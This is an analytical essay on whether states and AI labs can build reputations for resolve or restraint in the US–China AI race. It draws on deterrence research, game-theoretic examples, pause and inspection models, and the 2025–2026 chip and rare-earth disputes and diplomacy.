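A lab that wants a name for speed can announce that it will outspend everyone else, much as the chain store could invest in spare capacity. Some of this spending is hard to fake. *Who Can Say No?* points out that a company can't take back what it has already built, so building is a more credible warning than promising to spend later.

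No leading rival appears to have withdrawn in response to the spending. Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were all still developing frontier models when they joined Anthropic in signing the accord in September 2026. The spending may still have deterred other firms, since those that gave up before entering the race would leave little trace. A simpler explanation for the spending is that a lab with many customers needs chips to serve them. It would need those chips whether or not it wanted to deter anyone, so rivals learn little about its toughness from a large order.

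If one of Gan's three labs did leave, the race would slow. The remaining two would each spend 11% of their computing power on capability research instead of 50%. Takeoff would last about 28 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53%. Adding a fourth lab would raise capability research to 95% and the risk to 81%. For these figures, Gan assumes that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs, but finds that the risk still rises with more labs if each adds its own danger.

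Successful deterrence could therefore make AI development safer, at least for a time. If deterrence fails, the rivals stay in the race and the lab must still earn enough to pay its bills. A later pause by that lab would be a more costly signal than one by a lab without such debts, unless it could profit from the idle chips by using them to serve customers.

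## Whether states earn a reputation for resolve

Political scientists call a state's toughness its resolve, meaning how much risk of war it will accept to get what it wants. Resolve depends on how much the state values what is in dispute and how willing it is to bear the losses of fighting, neither of which other governments can observe directly. *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) defines a reputation for resolve as one for not backing down in a certain class of disputes. That class could be narrow or broad, so a government that gives way over chip exports might lose credibility only on trade, or also on other issues, including the defence of its allies.

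American leaders in the Cold War assumed that a state's response to one challenge affected its reputation for resolve in a very wide range of others. President Truman justified fighting in Korea by saying that inaction "would be an open invitation to new acts of aggression elsewhere". The economist Thomas Schelling supplied the theory for this view. He observed in *The Art of Commitment* that many territories are not worth a war, so a threat to defend them can easily sound like a bluff. He argued that if the United States ignored Soviet probes in one place, bolder ones would follow in others.

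### How one concession could invite the next challenge

*Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo 2015) describes how formal models usually represent a reputation for resolve. A challenger doesn't know how much a defender would concede rather than fight. Defenders with low resolve accept some demands that defenders with high resolve refuse, so a defender's response helps later challengers decide what to demand.

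Suppose challengers think the most a defender would concede is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 40. A challenger gains what it demands if the defender accepts, and loses 10 in a war if the defender refuses. The challenger's best demand is 15, which the defender accepts 62.5% of the time. The table shows what a second challenger should do.

| What the second challenger has seen | Most the defender would concede | Best demand | Expected gain |
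|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 40 | 15 | 5.6 |
| The defender conceded 15 | 15 to 40 | 15 | 15 |
| The defender refused and fought | 0 to 15 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

If raising a dispute reduces the second challenger's payoff by 8, it will challenge only a defender that has already conceded. These figures are for a defender that judges each demand on its own merits. A defender that looked ahead would refuse some demands it would otherwise accept, for the same reason that a weak chain store fights.

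The example also assumes that the two disputes are alike. If a defender's limit in one dispute were unrelated to its limit in the next, the second challenger would learn nothing from the defender's answer to the first. Schelling's claim depends on this connection, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo note that early deterrence theorists mostly assumed it without argument.

The theory of hegemonic stability holds that cooperation between states depends on one dominant power. Some versions portray that power as coercing other states, and some portray it as benevolent. In *Reputation and Hegemonic Stability*, Alt, Calvert and Humes (1988) fit both versions into one model of reputation between a leading state and its smaller partners, with repeated play and incomplete information. They illustrate the model with OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, and find that the limits of a dominant power's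 leadership look like natural features of games in which reputation matters.

### Governments that fight the first separatists

A government facing several restless ethnic groups is more like the chain store than a superpower is, because the groups want similar things and can watch each other's progress. *Building Reputation* (Walter 2006) examines all separatist movements between 1956 and 2002. It finds that governments were significantly less likely to accommodate a movement when the country had many ethnic groups and when land that might later be disputed was valuable. Governments that refused one movement were also less likely to face a second or third. *Reputation and Civil War*, also by Walter, argues that Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh to show its other minorities that secession would bring heavy losses.

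Walter's theory has four conditions. The government must expect further challenges, the challenges must be similar, other groups must be able to see its response, and they must be unsure how resolute it is.

Later researchers, using other data, did not always find the pattern. Bormann and Savun, in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, explain this by distinguishing concessions made after fighting from those made in peacetime. They studied 723 ethnic groups in 120 states from 1946 to 2013. When a government granted self-rule to one group after an armed conflict, the chance that another group would start a territorial war rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in the following year. The rise occurred only among groups with neither self-rule nor a share in central government, and it nearly disappeared within ten years.

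Self-rule granted without a prior war had no detectable effect of this kind, although the estimate was imprecise. This may be because a concession after fighting shows others that fighting works. In 1989 a rebel leader from India's Bodo minority said his group chose violence because the central government negotiated only with groups that showed their force.

### Mercer's objection: character or circumstances

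A state earns a reputation only if observers attribute its actions to its character. In *Reputation and International Politics*, Mercer tests this in a series of crises before the First World War and concludes that a reputation is not worth fighting for. Drawing on social psychology, he argues that people attribute conduct they dislike to character and conduct they like to circumstances.

When a state backs down, its adversary gets what it wanted and so concludes that circumstances forced the state to give in. When the state stands firm, the adversary is disappointed and attributes this to the state's stubborn character. An adversary can therefore come to see a state as resolute but not as irresolute, so a state that fights to avoid looking weak to its adversaries is trying to prevent a belief they would not have formed anyway. The prediction is reversed for allies, because they usually want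 the state to stand firm.

Mercer also finds that leaders misjudge what others think of them. In an essay quoted in Appel's *America’s Reputation Isn’t On The Line* (2013), he describes how Secretary of State Dean Acheson was certain in 1950 that American credibility was at stake in Korea. According to a further passage in The American Conservative's *The Cult of “Credibility”*, the French actually feared that American resolve would lead to a major war over unimportant territory.

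*Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation* examines how militant Islamists have viewed American and Soviet interventions since the 1980s. Mercer's theory predicts that firmness, which the militants disliked, would earn the two powers a reputation for resolve. The article finds instead that the militants' biases undermined any such reputation, which makes fighting for one look even less worthwhile.

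Explaining a state's behavior by its circumstances also doesn't rule out a reputation, because, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo point out, the same circumstances may recur. If a government gave way because it depended on a rival's exports, the rival can expect it to give way again while that dependence lasts, without forming any view of its character.

### Press's objection: power and interests

Daryl Press argues that leaders in a crisis don't consult an adversary's past conduct at all. In *The Credibility of Power* (2004), he studies German decision-making in the 1930s, when Britain and France repeatedly gave way to Hitler. If past conduct determined credibility, each retreat should have made the next threat less believable. Press finds that German leaders believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them when it shifted towards Germany. On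 this view, a country that has bluffed before can still make a convincing threat if it has the power to carry it out and an interest in doing so.

Harvey and Mitton (2015), in *Fighting for Credibility*, reply that no serious deterrence theorist claims that only past conduct counts. They also ask how an adversary knows a state's interests. Past acts are one of the main sources, so a test that sets reputation against interests may attribute to interests what observers learned from those acts. In the table above, too, the first answer matters only because it shows how much the defender values what is in dispute.

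Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo add that Press looked at the wrong moment. By the time a crisis begins, leaders have already formed a view of the opponent based on its record, and they spend their meetings on new information such as troop movements. The record should matter most earlier, when leaders decide whether to start a dispute.

Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, Foreign Minister Nicanor Costa Mendez had concluded from Suez, Rhodesia and other cases that Britain would negotiate over its colonies and not fight for them. Because Britain's record was discussed before the invasion, a historian who studied only the weeks between the invasion and the British fleet's arrival would find no direct evidence that reputation mattered. Britain did fight, which shows that a reputation can influence a challenger even when it is inaccurate.

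Harvey and Mitton's main case is less convincing. After Syria's army killed about 1,400 people with sarin in August 2013, President Obama threatened air strikes, partly to uphold an earlier warning. Syria then agreed to give up its chemical weapons. Harvey and Mitton argue that Syria agreed because American conduct in Bosnia, Kosovo and Iraq had made the threat believable. But American warships were already in the eastern Mediterranean, so Press could attribute the same outcome to American military power. International investigators later held Syria responsible for another sarin attack, in 2017, which suggests that the success was also incomplete.

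### How often states that backed down faced new challenges

Case studies can show what leaders said, but not whether states that back down are generally challenged more often. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested this with a data set of 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one started a dispute with the other.

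They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and a good one if it had used force and achieved its full aims. They left out ambiguous outcomes such as compromise, stalemate or defeat in war, because a country that loses to a much stronger opponent may look weak but resolute. Each reputation counted fully in the year after the event and faded to zero over a decade. They also accounted for relative power, distance, alliances, democracy and, in most tests, how many disputes the target had recently been in.

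| Comparison | How much likelier a new challenge was |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against not in ten years | More than 2.5 times |
| The same, allowing for number of recent disputes | More than 2 times |
| The same, leaving out the country it had yielded to | About 1.6 times |
| Yielded over territory, new disputes over territory only | More than 15 times |
| No victory in ten years, against a victory last year | 1.5 times |

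These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that backing down does a state no harm. They also count against Mercer's more specific prediction that adversaries form good reputations but not bad ones. The evidence for bad reputations is stronger than the evidence for good ones, because the benefit of a victory disappears when the analysis leaves out how many disputes a country has been in.

A state may yield because of a weakness missing from the data, such as a divided government, and the same weakness may attract the next challenger. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo repeated the test comparing each pair of countries only with itself at other times, and yielding still predicted challenges. This rules out lasting differences between pairs as the explanation, but a temporary weakness could still explain the result. The effect of yielding is also smaller than that of many factors critics emphasise,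 such as power.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. *When the world's at stake*, a reply to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks, accepts that a state's record probably has some influence on potential adversaries. It rejects the stronger claim that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another, and the quantitative evidence doesn't support that claim either.

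### Country, leader or issue

Reputation depends strongly on the issue in dispute. Having yielded in another kind of dispute had a far smaller effect on new territorial challenges than having yielded over territory, and that effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Disputes over the nature of a regime showed a similar pattern, but disputes over policy did not, possibly because that category mixes very different quarrels. Export controls would fall into the policy category, so the history of territorial disputes is an uncertain guide to them.

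States faced about the same additional risk whether or not the leader who had backed down was still in office, which suggests that the reputation attaches to the country. According to a later article, *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, scholars increasingly agree that reputations attach to leaders as well as states. The article adds that leaders can earn reputations at home, and cites a report that one of President Reagan's domestic political actions impressed Soviet officials. Foreign governments might similarly judge how far a president would go in an AI race partly by how he treats American labs.

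### Chips and rare earths as repeated encounters

The United States and China have tested each other's resolve over the materials and equipment that AI depends on. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it tightened the rules to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to stay just within them. In April 2025 it restricted Nvidia's H20, another chip made for the Chinese market. That same month, in response to American tariffs, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. Some foreign carmakers soon ran short of magnets.

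In July 2025 the United States said it would allow H20 sales after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to the agreement on magnets, but also argued that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. In late September the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies. In October China announced much broader rare-earth controls, including case-by-case review of exports used to make advanced chips. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in late October, each side suspended its latest measure for a year. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a considerably more powerful chip than the H20.

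Schelling's account implies that the July concession taught China that pressure works, which led to the October controls. Bormann and Savun's finding supports this explanation, because the concession came after a fight. But the October controls also came days after a new American restriction, and would make sense as retaliation even if China had learned nothing in July. Press would say that both governments were responding to China's power, since American industry could not quickly replace Chinese rare earths.

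How much China should have learned about American resolve depends on why Washington relaxed the rules. Suppose Chinese officials thought there was a 50% chance that the United States was resolute, meaning that it would normally hold firm under pressure, and an 80% chance that an irresolute government would allow the sales. If a resolute government had only a 10% chance of allowing them, the officials should lower their estimate that the United States is resolute to 11%. If a resolute government had a 50% chance of allowing them, because it wanted the revenue and influence anyway, the estimate should fall only to 38%.

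Walter's conditions fit this contest fairly well. The two governments expect to meet again, they publish their rules, and neither knows how much economic damage the other will accept. The condition that disputes be similar is more doubtful. Giving way on the H20 is good evidence of how the United States will act on the next chip, weaker evidence of how it will act in other trade disputes, and very weak evidence of whether it would slow its own AI development.

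### Whether resolve could keep a rival out of the race

Most of this research is about whether resolve can stop a rival from making demands. To deter China from competing in AI, the United States would have to persuade it that competing was worse than falling behind. Toughness deters challengers in the chain-store game, but in the RAND game it gives the other side no reason to stop racing, because against a rival that is certain to race, the payoff from racing is 2 higher than the payoff from restraint, however great the shared danger.

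That would change if racing were too expensive or too unlikely to succeed. If China had to spend more than 2 to accelerate, it would do better to hold back. If it were so far behind that racing raised its chance of being first by only 5 percentage points instead of 25, the gain would be 0.4, and any expense above that would deter it. Chip controls could help by making computing more expensive and slowing Chinese labs. They would then work through power, as Press would expect, even if China thought the United States irresolute. Each relaxation of the controls reduces this effect, whatever it does to China's beliefs about American resolve.

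The controls also give China more reason to make its own chips. After the United States reopened sales of the H20, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. They may have wanted to protect domestic chipmakers in any case, but the decision is what one would expect from a government that had decided it could not rely on American supplies. It does not suggest that American toughness had persuaded China to give up.

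American refusals to slow down have a weakness similar to that of threats. Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark that the United States could not pause because China wouldn't was compatible with both a government that would pause if China did and one that would race regardless and finds China a convenient reason. Chinese leaders who believe they face the second type should keep racing, which would supply evidence for Bessent's claim that China won't pause.

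A threat can deter only if the other side expects to escape the penalty by complying. The United States could, for example, tie the strictness of its chip controls to how fast China develops its most dangerous systems. It instead tied its 2025 relaxations of those controls to magnets, revenue and trade, which gave China no reason to expect a reward for restraint.

If Mercer is right about how adversaries explain each other's behavior, Chinese officials would attribute American racing, which they dislike, to the country's character, and any American restraint, which they would welcome, to shortages, lobbying or technical trouble. This would deepen the imbalance, because the United States would gain a reputation for racing much more easily than it could lose one.

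## How a state ahead in AI could show restraint

A reputation for racing could also lead to war. If China came to believe that the United States was close to a decisive strategic advantage and would use it to end China's independence, it might attack while it still could. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by L. C. R. Patell and O. E. Guest, examines how the United States could make such an attack less likely. In the paper, a restrained state may build AI as fast as it likes, but it does not use AI to threaten another country's survival.

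Patell and Guest consider it unclear whether such an advantage is possible, but their argument assumes only that a rival fears it. The rival may also count private labs' abilities as the government's own. Patell and Guest cite a finding that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo system had mastered the game of Go, as an extension of American state power.

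### A rival that can attack first

In the model in the paper's appendices, the leading state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, while its rival knows only the probability of each. The leader first chooses a signal. The rival observes it and decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader acquires its advantage and decides whether to use it against its rival.

The numbers below are illustrative and fit the model's assumptions.

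| | Restrained leader | Aggressive leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rival attacks first** | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| **Leader never uses its advantage** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Leader uses its advantage** | 0 | 60 | −100 |

Without a signal, the rival loses 20 if it attacks. If it waits, it loses 100 if the leader is aggressive and nothing otherwise, so it attacks when the chance that the leader is aggressive is above 20%. If that chance is 40%, the rival attacks, even though there is a 60% chance that the leader would have left it alone.

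An aggressive leader would also prefer a deal. If it promised never to use its advantage and the rival believed it, both would get 0 instead of −20. But breaking the promise would later earn the leader 60, so the rival would not believe it. Robert Powell argued in his 2006 article *War as a Commitment Problem* that a large shift in power can lead to war even when both sides know everything about each other, because the state that is growing stronger cannot commit to how it will act later. Better information about types would therefore protect a restrained leader from attack, but not an aggressive one.

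### Four kinds of costly signal

In 1997 James Fearon distinguished two ways for a state to make its intentions believable. It can tie its hands, so that it suffers if it later breaks its word, or sink costs, which it incurs immediately whatever it does later. Kai Quek's 2021 classification adds installment costs and reducible costs. In Patell and Guest's model, the four kinds of signal differ only in when the leader bears the cost.

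| Signal | Example in AI | When the leader bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty | Only if it uses its advantage |
| Sunk cost | A large research programme to make AI models respect sovereignty | In every case |
| Installment cost | Yearly funding for foreign inspectors at its data centres | Later, unless the rival attacks first |
| Reducible cost | Chips that a third country will seize if the leader breaks its word | If it uses its advantage or the rival attacks |

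A sunk cost cannot distinguish a restrained leader from an aggressive one. A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid a war. An aggressive one would accept up to 80, because it would avoid the same war and then gain 60. An aggressive leader would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would, and only an aggressive leader would accept a cost of 50. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

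Fearon was studying threats, where the incentives are the opposite of those in reassurance. A state that badly wants to keep a territory will sacrifice more than an indifferent state to show that it would fight, so a sunk cost can be good evidence of resolve. In reassurance, the state that the rival should fear most gains the most from being believed.

Tying hands can prevent the war if the penalty for using the advantage is 60 or more. Even an aggressive leader then gains nothing by using its advantage, so both types accept the penalty and the rival has no reason to attack. The penalty works as a binding commitment and doesn't reveal the leader's type.

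The signal separates the types only if an aggressive leader refuses a penalty that a restrained one accepts. Patell and Guest find that this can happen if an aggressive leader is also afraid to leave its advantage unused, for instance because the rival might catch up. Suppose leaving it unused would reduce the leader's payoff by 40, and the penalty is 90. If an aggressive leader accepted the penalty, it would get −30 by using its advantage and −40 by not using it, so it prefers to refuse and be attacked, which gives it −20. A restrained leader accepts and gets 0. The signal then reveals the leader's type but doesn't prevent war with an aggressive leader.

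Reducible costs give the same two solutions. A leader that deposits 60 loses it if the rival attacks anyway, and ends up with −80. The advantage of reducible costs is that the penalty doesn't depend on anyone being willing to punish the leader.

That willingness is doubtful. American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary if their own country benefited. Foreign governments usually punish each other through later dealings, but a dominant state might no longer need their trust. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because a country may prefer setting a prosperous example for others to ruling them by force. But they think this penalty would probably not be enough on its own.

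A reputation for restraint can help in two ways. A rival may find promises from a state with a good record easier to believe, and the state has more reputation to lose by breaking them. In a survey experiment that Patell and Guest cite, the political scientist Makito Takei concluded that the prospect of losing reputation can make assurances credible. The survey could not test whether this would hold for a prize as large as world dominance.

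Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) argues that states can reassure each other. In Kydd's theory, two states are each unsure whether the other wants security or expansion. A state that wants security can show this by making a concession so risky that an expansionist state would not copy it. Kydd argues that the Cold War ended partly because Soviet concessions on missiles and troops in Europe persuaded Western governments that Soviet aims had changed.

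The difference lies mainly in how much a state can gain later by being trusted. Suppose a concession requires an expansionist state to give up present opportunities worth 30. It refuses if being trusted later is worth 10 to it, but concedes and waits if being trusted is worth 80, as in the example above. Kydd's mechanism could therefore work between the United States and China while AI gives neither of them a chance of dominance, but fail once one of them is close to it.

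### When power and governments change

Patell and Guest identify two further difficulties, and call the first the power-shift problem. A state's present conduct shows how it behaves while other states can still resist it, but it might act differently once they can't. Penalties can also lose their force. If AI made the American economy many times larger, a deposit that seems enormous today could become trivial.

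They suggest several ways to keep the penalty large. The deposit could grow with the economy, or be made up of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. If it were made up of chips in another country, the United States could leave them there indefinitely and still use them remotely, so there would be no date after which it could safely break its promise. But a state strong enough to conquer its rival might also be strong enough to take the chips back, unless the host noticed the attack and destroyed the chips first.

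Another proposal is automatic degradation, in which key military or financial systems would lock or destroy themselves after a first strike. The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a complaint of serious non-compliance would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. An automatic penalty is harder to evade, but one triggered by a false alarm could be disastrous.

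The second difficulty is the type-shift problem. Standard signalling models assume a player's type is fixed, but elections replace governments, and leaders can change their aims as dominance comes within reach. When Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, he had two years left in office. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Trump had told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Even if Xi believed him completely, he could not learn from the remark how the next president would act.

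Suppose the rival in the model is certain that the leader is restrained today, but sees a 5% chance each year that it will turn aggressive for good. The chance that it has turned aggressive is about 19% after four years and 23% after five. If nothing else restrained an aggressive leader, the rival would tolerate an advantage four years away but not one five years away.

Patell and Guest argue that such shifts can undo the solution in which both types accept a penalty, but this happens only if the new government would gain more from dominance than the penalty was set to offset. A penalty of 60 would restrain a newly aggressive government that gained 60 from dominance, but not one that gained 100. The problem is more serious in the separating solution, where a government that turned aggressive after accepting the penalty of 90 would use its advantage, because it would get −30 by using it and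 −40 by leaving it unused.

Institutions can keep a promise in force after the people who made it are gone. Patell and Guest propose giving Congress more control over the first use of force, and restricting the government's power to withhold information from congressional committees about secret AI-derived weapons. The wording of such laws would matter. One earlier bill on war powers covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might meet neither condition.

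### Taking the option away

A foreclosure guarantee would make it very difficult or impossible for the leader to use its advantage, so the leader's type would no longer matter. The United States could build AI systems that lack the abilities needed for conquest, such as designing decisive new weapons, or systems that have those abilities but always refuse to use them for conquest. It could also build weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s under the name "active shields".

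Each version faces large technical obstacles:

- Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably.
- A rival would have to confirm that the known systems are harmless and also that no secret ones exist.
- An AI that helps only with ordinary science could still produce inventions with military uses.
- A harmless system might help to build a dangerous successor. A rule that every successor must keep the guarantee would prevent this, but it would also make mistakes in the system's goals harder to correct.

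Active shields would have to make up most of the arsenal, or a rival would fear the remaining weapons. The shields would also need to recognise an attack correctly, and each side would have an interest in fooling them. A simpler restriction is to build missiles that disable themselves on entering a particular country's airspace, since they have to determine only their own location.

A guarantee can help without being perfect. In the example, a rival that sees a 40% chance that the leader is aggressive will attack if the leader does nothing. If the leader offers a guarantee that the rival thinks is 60% likely to hold, the rival no longer attacks, because it now puts the chance of being dominated at 16% (a 40% chance that the leader is aggressive times a 40% chance that the guarantee fails).

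### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest use the same reasoning to answer the objection that no promise could be fully credible. A rival doesn't need to be certain of American restraint, only to think that waiting is better than war. It may prefer to wait because it doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it.

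Suppose China thinks there is a 60% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States will gain it if so, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it. The chance of domination is 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.40, or about 14%, which is too low to justify an attack that would itself do China 20 units of harm. If China also expected the advantage to be temporary, and therefore only half as harmful, it would tolerate a chance of domination of up to 40%.

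Small penalties can also matter if aggressive governments differ in how much they would gain from dominance. Suppose an aggressive leader's gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 120. A penalty of 60 would restrain half of such leaders. A rival that saw a 40% chance of facing an aggressive leader would then face a 20% chance of domination, which is just low enough for it to wait.

The reply is weaker if the rival has an option less damaging to itself than war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a future in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. If China would lose 5 from sabotage instead of 20 from war, and sabotage was just as effective, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of domination was above 5%. Measures strong enough to prevent a war might therefore not prevent sabotage. The paper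 lists credible ways to promise non-aggression among the open questions about moving from mutual threats to a verified agreement.

Signals of restraint can also do harm. New rules for AI-derived weapons might convince a rival that the United States expects to have such weapons soon, and so encourage the rival to race or attack.

### A pause that both sides can check

The leading state could also hold back from building the most powerful systems. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. In the model, the follower learns much of what it knows from the leader but has less left to learn from it as the gap narrows, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

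A unilateral pause is weak evidence of restraint, because an aggressive government could also pause without losing its lead. A state with a 12-month lead could stop for six months and still be ahead.

The danger in a mutual pause is that one side secretly continues development. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that advances undetected gets 3.2, and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors discover the breach in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1. The country behind in AI has no reason to cheat if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32%, because its average payoff from cheating is then at most 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or just under 2.5.

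At the start of the pause, inspectors have 12 months to discover a secret project. But both countries continue to add chips, so a secret project could move faster the later it began. After a year the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. Inspections must become more intensive to keep the same chance of discovery, and after 18.9 months they cost more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of inspections would move that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it would mean the agreement is never worthwhile. Gan compares these results with Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a five-year pause.

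The countries in this model know each other's payoffs, so neither has a reputation. Trust could partly replace inspections. With Gan's payoffs and no inspections, a country that meant to keep its word would prefer the pause to a race if it thought the other side was at least 21% likely to keep its word too. But cheaters would also sign, and the other side's trust doesn't change how intensive inspections must be to deter them.

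Gan chose these values for illustration and favours the follower by assuming that catching up with the paused leader is decisive. With the same values, the leader would still reach the final stage of development first after restarting. Gan also does not count the military secrets that inspectors might learn among the drawbacks of inspection, and this risk could make real governments less willing to admit inspectors.

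### What the US–China dialogue would cost an aggressive state

The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed to much less than a pause. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they decided to begin a dialogue on AI (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). In September they added a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

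The September announcement of a US-China channel for AI incidents left most details open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start operating, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo explains that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on.

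On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen nine days later. It is unclear whether that conversation was the exchange promised by November or whether officials also met separately. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. China's state news agency, Xinhua, was less specific, reporting only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

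An aggressive government would give up very little by taking any of these steps. It would give up nothing by agreeing to talk. Better testing would make its own systems more reliable, and it could withhold any testing method that revealed a military secret. It could keep humans in charge of every military decision and still order a conquest. Neither side has described a way to check whether the other keeps its promise of human control.

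Suppose a rival is 60% sure that the United States is restrained, and that 95% of aggressive governments would also have taken these steps. The rival's confidence should then rise only to 61%. For it to reach 80%, the level at which the rival would no longer attack in the first example, fewer than 38% of aggressive governments would have to be willing to take the same steps.

The pledge on human control is slightly better evidence about type shift. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, a very different American president has now accepted a broader version of that principle, which suggests that the principle can survive at least one change of government.

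The incident channel could reveal more once the countries use it. Reporting an accident in a secret military project would be embarrassing for any government, and worse for one preparing to dominate its rival. Silence would be hard to interpret, because the rival wouldn't know whether an accident had happened. The best test would be an incident with victims abroad, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign hospital's computers, because the other government could compare its own findings with what it had been told. Even if both governments were aggressive, a prompt warning could stop one of them from mistaking an accident for an attack.

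Patell and Guest see diplomacy mainly as a way to negotiate stronger measures and to renew assurances as governments change. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by VOA, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support.

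American policy on chips could also cancel out a small gain in trust. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Either a restrained or an aggressive government might do this to protect its lead, so the rule is weak evidence of American intentions. But it could still change China's estimate of American power. In the earlier example, China waited because it saw a 14% chance of domination. If chip controls raised its estimate of the chance of an American advantage from 60% to 90%, the chance of domination would rise to about 22%, and attacking would become the better choice even though China's opinion of American intentions had not changed.
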